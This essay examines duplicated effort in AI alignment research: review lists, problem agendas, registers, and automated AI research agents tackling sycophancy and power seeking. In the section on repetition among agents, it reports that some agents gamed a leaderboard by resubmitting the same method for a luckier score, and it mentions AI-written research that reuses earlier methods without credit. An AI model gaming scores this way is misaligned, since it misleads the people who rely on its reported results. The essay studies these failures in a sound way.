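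Outsiders don't know how much of their alignment research companies leave unpublished. Arb Research used only public information and says its picture of the field is therefore off by an unknown factor. Its staff estimates suggest the missing share could be large.

| Research agenda | Estimated full-time staff | Public outputs listed for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting training to improve a model's behaviour | over 500 | 18 |
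| Removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 10–50 | 18 |
| Testing whether models secretly pursue their own goals | 30–60 | 7 |
| Attacking models to find their weaknesses | over 100 | 57 |

The first row has at least ten times as many people as the second, most of them at AI companies, yet the review lists the same number of outputs for both. The difference in outputs per person doesn't measure unpublished research, because the company teams also do ordinary product work and the lists are selective. But an outside team could easily spend months on a training method that a company had already tried and never reported.

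Nobody seems to have measured how often alignment researchers duplicate each other's work. A survey asking recent conference authors Martyn's question about late finds could give a first estimate. If 7% of 300 respondents reported duplicated work, the true rate of noticed duplication would probably be between 4% and 10%.

### Related-work sections and yearly reviews

Alignment researchers have complained about reinvention for years. *Why I'm less of a shill for related work sections* (2026) includes part of a 2022 draft that said posts on the field's forums cited too little and that people were therefore "rederiving the same results". The draft called for more posts to include a related-work section, which compares the work with earlier research. Some researchers objected that academics had nothing useful to offer, or disliked sharing credit with them.

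By 2026 the draft's author had lost faith in the idea. After reviewing papers for machine-learning conferences, the author concluded that many related-work sections misrepresent the papers they cite, and that writing one rarely leads people to search systematically. Language models have made it even easier to write these sections without reading much. This is one person's experience, but it fits the evidence from medicine, where many of the new propofol trials cited a review but did not follow its advice.

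The same post argues that junior researchers know the literature is important but often haven't learned to read a paper quickly or check that they have understood it. Teaching them, or writing reviews for them, would help more than another formal requirement. The post also says that people who dismissed AI safety research as "already done in 1985" were generally wrong, because earlier papers rarely contain the exact answer. If so, better reading would more often improve a project than make it unnecessary.

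Arb Research has published its review every year since 2023. The 2025 edition divides the field into about 70 research agendas. Entries typically list recent papers, some of the people involved, funders and published criticisms, and many include an estimate of staff numbers. The team spent about two hours on each entry. If each agenda counts as one entry, that comes to roughly 140 hours, not counting the time spent collecting links and checking drafts. This is very little time for a field of several hundred full-time researchers. If the review saved each of 600 researchers an hour, the total saving would be about four times those 140 hours.

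A yearly review doesn't cover work published since its last edition. If papers appear at a steady rate, the average delay before a paper can be included is six months, which matters more in a field where over half the papers are from the latest year. The entries are also too broad to show whether someone has run a particular experiment. But researchers can use them to find the right people to ask, which is one of the review's stated purposes.

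In a comment on the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, someone from AE Studio, a company whose research it covers, reported that the review listed three of the company's outputs with correct links but invented titles. A criticism listed in the same entry did not exist. Arb Research had used language models to extract details from pages and sort them, and people checked the results. The team has said it is considering continuous updates, which would shorten the delay but leave less time to catch such errors.

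The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is written for governments and reviews the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. Its first edition appeared in January 2025, followed by two shorter updates that year. Policymakers can use it to learn what experts broadly accept, but researchers planning an experiment need much finer detail.

### Problems that never close

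The Erdős list went out of date because nobody had noticed that some of its problems had been answered. A list of alignment problems is hard to keep current for a more basic reason, which is that many of the problems have no answer that would let anyone cross them off.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a good example. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its three lead writers were Sören Mindermann, Oskar Galeev and Stephen Casper, the critic of reinvention in interpretability research. It updates a first edition from 2025, and both came out of meetings that Singapore organised. One of its priorities is "harder cyber capability evaluations", meaning tougher tests of whether AI systems can carry out cyberattacks. Researchers will need new tests each time models improve, so this priority could stay on the list indefinitely.

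A funder can use such a list to see which subjects need money. It is less useful for preventing duplication, because ten teams could all work on harder cyber evaluations and still build the same test. The 2026 edition also calls for companies and countries to share information and collaborate on safety research, even when they compete in other areas. Doing so would prevent more duplication than the list does.

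*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) is more specific about who is best placed to act on each problem, such as developers, regulators or outside evaluators. It sorts problems by whether experts disagree about the science, current practice conflicts with established risk management, or organisations have failed to do what everyone recommends. Its authors can update the list through an online repository, but the list does not record who has already started work on a problem.

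Older lists aimed at individual researchers were more detailed. Around the start of 2023, Neel Nanda posted 200 concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network. Many of the problems were small enough for a newcomer to attempt. But the field's priorities changed quickly, including those of Nanda's own team at Google DeepMind. Someone who picked a problem from the list at the end of 2025 might have been the first to solve it but produced little that anyone needed.

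In January 2025, Lee Sharkey and colleagues published a long paper, "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability". A published paper doesn't reflect later progress unless its authors revise it. Arb Research thought "Open Problems" offered a strong framework but did not find it useful for describing what researchers were doing.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has published its own alignment agenda and also funds outside research. Doing both could do more to prevent needless repetition than publishing a list alone, because grant applicants have to describe their plans and the institute can see when two of them propose nearly the same project. It could then introduce them, ask one to use a different method, or decide that two attempts are worthwhile. It can't do this for company projects that don't need a grant.

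### Finding out who has started

The *Shallow review* already partly serves as a register, because it names people who work on each agenda. It also lists active organisations that published nothing that year and has a "graveyard" of abandoned agendas. Federal staff in GAO's survey had learned of duplication far more often from colleagues than from registers, so a list of names might prevent more repetition than a detailed database that few people search.

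A fuller register would suit fellowship programmes best. Programme staff already know what their fellows plan to do, and many projects start at about the same time. Staff at several programmes could exchange one-paragraph descriptions before the projects begin and tell fellows about close matches. Sharing plans is less risky for fellows than for established researchers, because fellows could work with the other team or still change their topic easily.

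Company researchers would be harder to persuade to register their projects. Describing a training method that makes a model more honest may also reveal how the company trains its models, and American firms gave similar reasons for staying out of the Smithsonian exchange. A voluntary register would probably contain many fellowship projects and very little company work, which outsiders know least about.

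A record of failed attempts carries less risk. Google DeepMind published its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders in 2025, so other teams could use them to decide whether to continue. Most failures are too small for a paper, and few researchers want to spend a week writing about something that didn't work. AI agents reduce that burden because they record every experiment as they go. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) suggests that such logs could save later researchers from repeating the same failures. The logs would need to be searchable and public, but companies may be reluctant to release them.

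### When AI agents repeat one another

AI agents now do some alignment research, and early evidence suggested that they would repeat themselves very often. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) describes an experiment in which a language model produced 4,000 short research ideas on each of several topics. An idea counted as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier one was above 0.8, and only 200 of the 4,000 were not duplicates.

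Producing more ideas would have helped very little. If the model had been drawing at random from 200 equally likely ideas, its first 200 attempts would have covered about 127 of them and its first 1,000 nearly all, so the last 3,000 would have added almost nothing. In the real experiment, the number of distinct ideas levelled off similarly. The figure of 200 depends on the threshold, as with Bikard's twin papers. Today's models are also much stronger than those of 2024.

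Stronger models still tend to choose the same approaches. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues gave nine agents the problem of training a strong AI model using only labels from a weaker one, which makes mistakes. They scored each attempt by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

(trained model − weak model) / (ideal model − weak model)

Here the ideal model is the strong model trained on correct labels. If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the ideal model 80% and the trained model 75%, the score is 0.75. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

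The team compared agents that chose their own direction with agents that were each given a different starting direction. It sorted their ideas into eleven families of methods and measured variety with Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of agents using each family. For nine agents, entropy would be 3.2 bits if each used a different family, and 0.8 bits if seven used one family and two used another. Agents that chose their own direction soon concentrated on a few families, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. Those with assigned directions stayed more varied, improved faster and finished with a higher score.

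*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) found even stronger convergence that August. Five agents at a time tried to reduce each of ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models. Across all runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer some answers over others.

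These figures overstate the duplication, because two methods in the same family can use different data or settings. Much of the apparent repetition was also gradual improvement of a method that worked. The agents were supposed to build on each other's results, and they shared a forum, a leaderboard and copies of their code. Their scores kept rising even though their ideas did not become more varied. On two of the ten problems, they switched to another family of methods when it worked better.

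The two studies had conflicting results on whether variety helps. In the August study, giving five agents different ideas from human researchers did not improve their results. This may be because the human ideas were specific proposals, while the April agents started from vague directions and worked out the details themselves. The April team also tried giving agents a large pool of specific ideas in advance, which worked much worse. Assigning agents broad directions makes sense because it takes almost no effort, but the evidence that it helps comes mainly from one problem.

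Another way to increase variety is to reject familiar ideas. Chen and colleagues ran two extra agents whose methods an AI judge had to accept as novel. The novelty score of the best method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. In a separate test using long conversations, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, so a rule that always rejected familiar methods would have discarded the better method for sycophancy.

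Some repetition was cheating. The researchers flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of these an agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Someone reading the leaderboard might have mistaken the second result for an improvement. An agent replicating the method honestly would have reported both scores and averaged them.

### Does sharing results help?

*MACC* (2026) argues that adding many AI agents to research without a way to share unfinished work will multiply redundant experiments. It offers no measurements, but Chen's team tested part of the idea by removing features from its system one at a time. With the forum, the agents closed 23.3% of the gap between the original model's sycophancy score and a perfect score, compared with 17.1% without it. Removing the shared literature review reduced the share closed from 29.4% to 20.7%.

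Each result comes from a single run, and the two complete systems used for comparison differed by six percentage points, about as much as the forum appeared to add. Chance could therefore explain the forum's effect. The literature review looks somewhat more useful. Four agents wrote it before the experiments began, preparation of a kind that Swiss trial researchers often skipped for lack of time.

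How agents search the shared record may also matter. In development runs, Wen and colleagues found that agents did best when they had copies of all the findings and could browse them freely. Keyword search worked less well. So did a more flexible search tool, because the agents still typed keywords into it. Browsing lets an agent come across results it would not have known to look for.

Repetition among agents wastes little money. Chen's agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the graphics processor, while the human researchers received $150. An agent could repeat a ten-hour search for about $40. The larger waste is the time people spend reading the results and deciding which are new.

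### AI as a literature searcher

An AI tool that checks every new idea against earlier papers would be the easiest remedy to spread, because most researchers already have access to one. How well it works depends on its recall, the share of relevant earlier papers it finds.

There seems to be no reliable figure for recall in alignment research. Arb Research tried using AI to collect and sort its links, but the AI missed many papers and Arb ended up checking the candidates by hand. Google DeepMind's agent found existing answers to nine Erdős problems, but nobody knows how many others it missed. To measure recall, researchers could collect cases in which a later author admitted that someone else had the idea first, then give a search tool only the later idea and see how often it found the earlier paper. The test should include pairs of papers that use different terms for the same idea, such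 as "superposition" and "entanglement".

AI models can also reuse earlier work without crediting it. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025), 13 experts compared 50 AI-written research documents with the existing literature. They judged that 24% either paraphrased an earlier method step by step or borrowed heavily from one, without acknowledging the source. With only 50 documents, the true share could be from about 14% to 37%. Earlier studies had asked experts to judge how novel AI-written ideas were, while Gupta and Pruthi asked them to look for sources, which takes more effort. In their tests, automated plagiarism detectors did poorly on deliberately copied ideas.

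A search tool that raises too many false alarms could do harm. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed projects would repeat earlier work, and the tool flags 80% of those but also 10% of the original projects. It would flag 40 duplicates and 95 original projects, so only about 30% of its warnings would be right. If researchers dropped every flagged project, they would lose more than two original projects for each duplicate they avoided. They should instead read the paper the tool found and decide whether it answers their question.

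### The danger of narrowing the field

Efforts to reduce duplication could also leave researchers with too few approaches. If funders, fellowship programmes and AI agents all work from the same list of problems, they may concentrate on those and neglect everything else. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) points out that each idea from a language model can seem novel even when the set as a whole is narrow. A person who judges the ideas one at a time would not notice how similar they are.

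This matters for safety because developers often plan to use several protections at once. Suppose two protections each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. If they have the same weakness, both fail 10% of the time and the second adds nothing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines how far seven alignment techniques share seven ways of failing. The 98% agreement on how to reduce sycophancy is worrying for the same reason, since any flaw in that approach would affect almost every solution.

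Human researchers have also crowded into the same topics. Arb Research listed 44 outputs on sparse coding, which includes sparse autoencoders, in the year that Google DeepMind gave the method a lower priority. It listed only four on mild optimisation, which aims to build AI systems that settle for a good enough result instead of pushing a goal to extremes. These counts don't show which subject deserved more attention, but publishing them can help researchers find neglected topics, so reviews need not narrow the field.

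Theorists have sometimes had the opposite problem of too little overlap. The review quotes Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical foundations of alignment, as having felt "an overall trend of divergence" during a decade in the field, as collaborators drifted apart over matters of taste. Demski said this had begun to change. When researchers each pursue their own programme, some overlap would help because someone else would then understand the work well enough to find its mistakes.

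### How much duplication to tolerate

Searching takes time, so trying to prevent every duplicate isn't worthwhile. Suppose a project takes 400 hours, there is a 5% chance that someone has already done it, and the researcher would otherwise find out halfway through. If a search has a 50% chance of finding the earlier work, it saves 5 hours on average (0.05 × 0.5 × 200). That justifies searching for an afternoon, but not for a month. A longer search makes sense for a large experiment, or when the reading would improve the project anyway.

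Alignment research also needs more replication than most fields. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that other teams should routinely try to break each safety result, and that funders and journals should reward this work at least as highly as the original discovery. Testing every paper this way would be too expensive, but there is a strong case for testing results that companies rely on when they release a model.

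Recent attempts to reuse the agents' methods show that repeating work can reveal a lot. Chen's team found that its best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Wen's team tried two of its agents' methods on new kinds of task, and one failed on computer code. The team also tried another leading method on a production-scale Claude model, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. A novelty check might have flagged all of these tests as repeats.

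Another reason to tolerate repeated work is that the field is young. Its researchers don't yet agree on which problems matter or what would count as solving them, so two people who set out to do the same project may end up with different results. Rederiving a known result in a week can also be good training for newcomers, as long as their supervisor knows the result isn't new and nobody spends another three months writing it up as if it were.

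Repetition caused by company secrecy is the hardest kind to justify. An outside team that unknowingly repeats a company's failed experiment gains some research experience, but it can't learn from the company's experiment, and the company can compare the two sets of results only if the team publishes. Even a short public note on which method failed, and on what size of model, would help other teams decide whether to try it. The note would take the company a few hours and need not reveal how it trains its best models.
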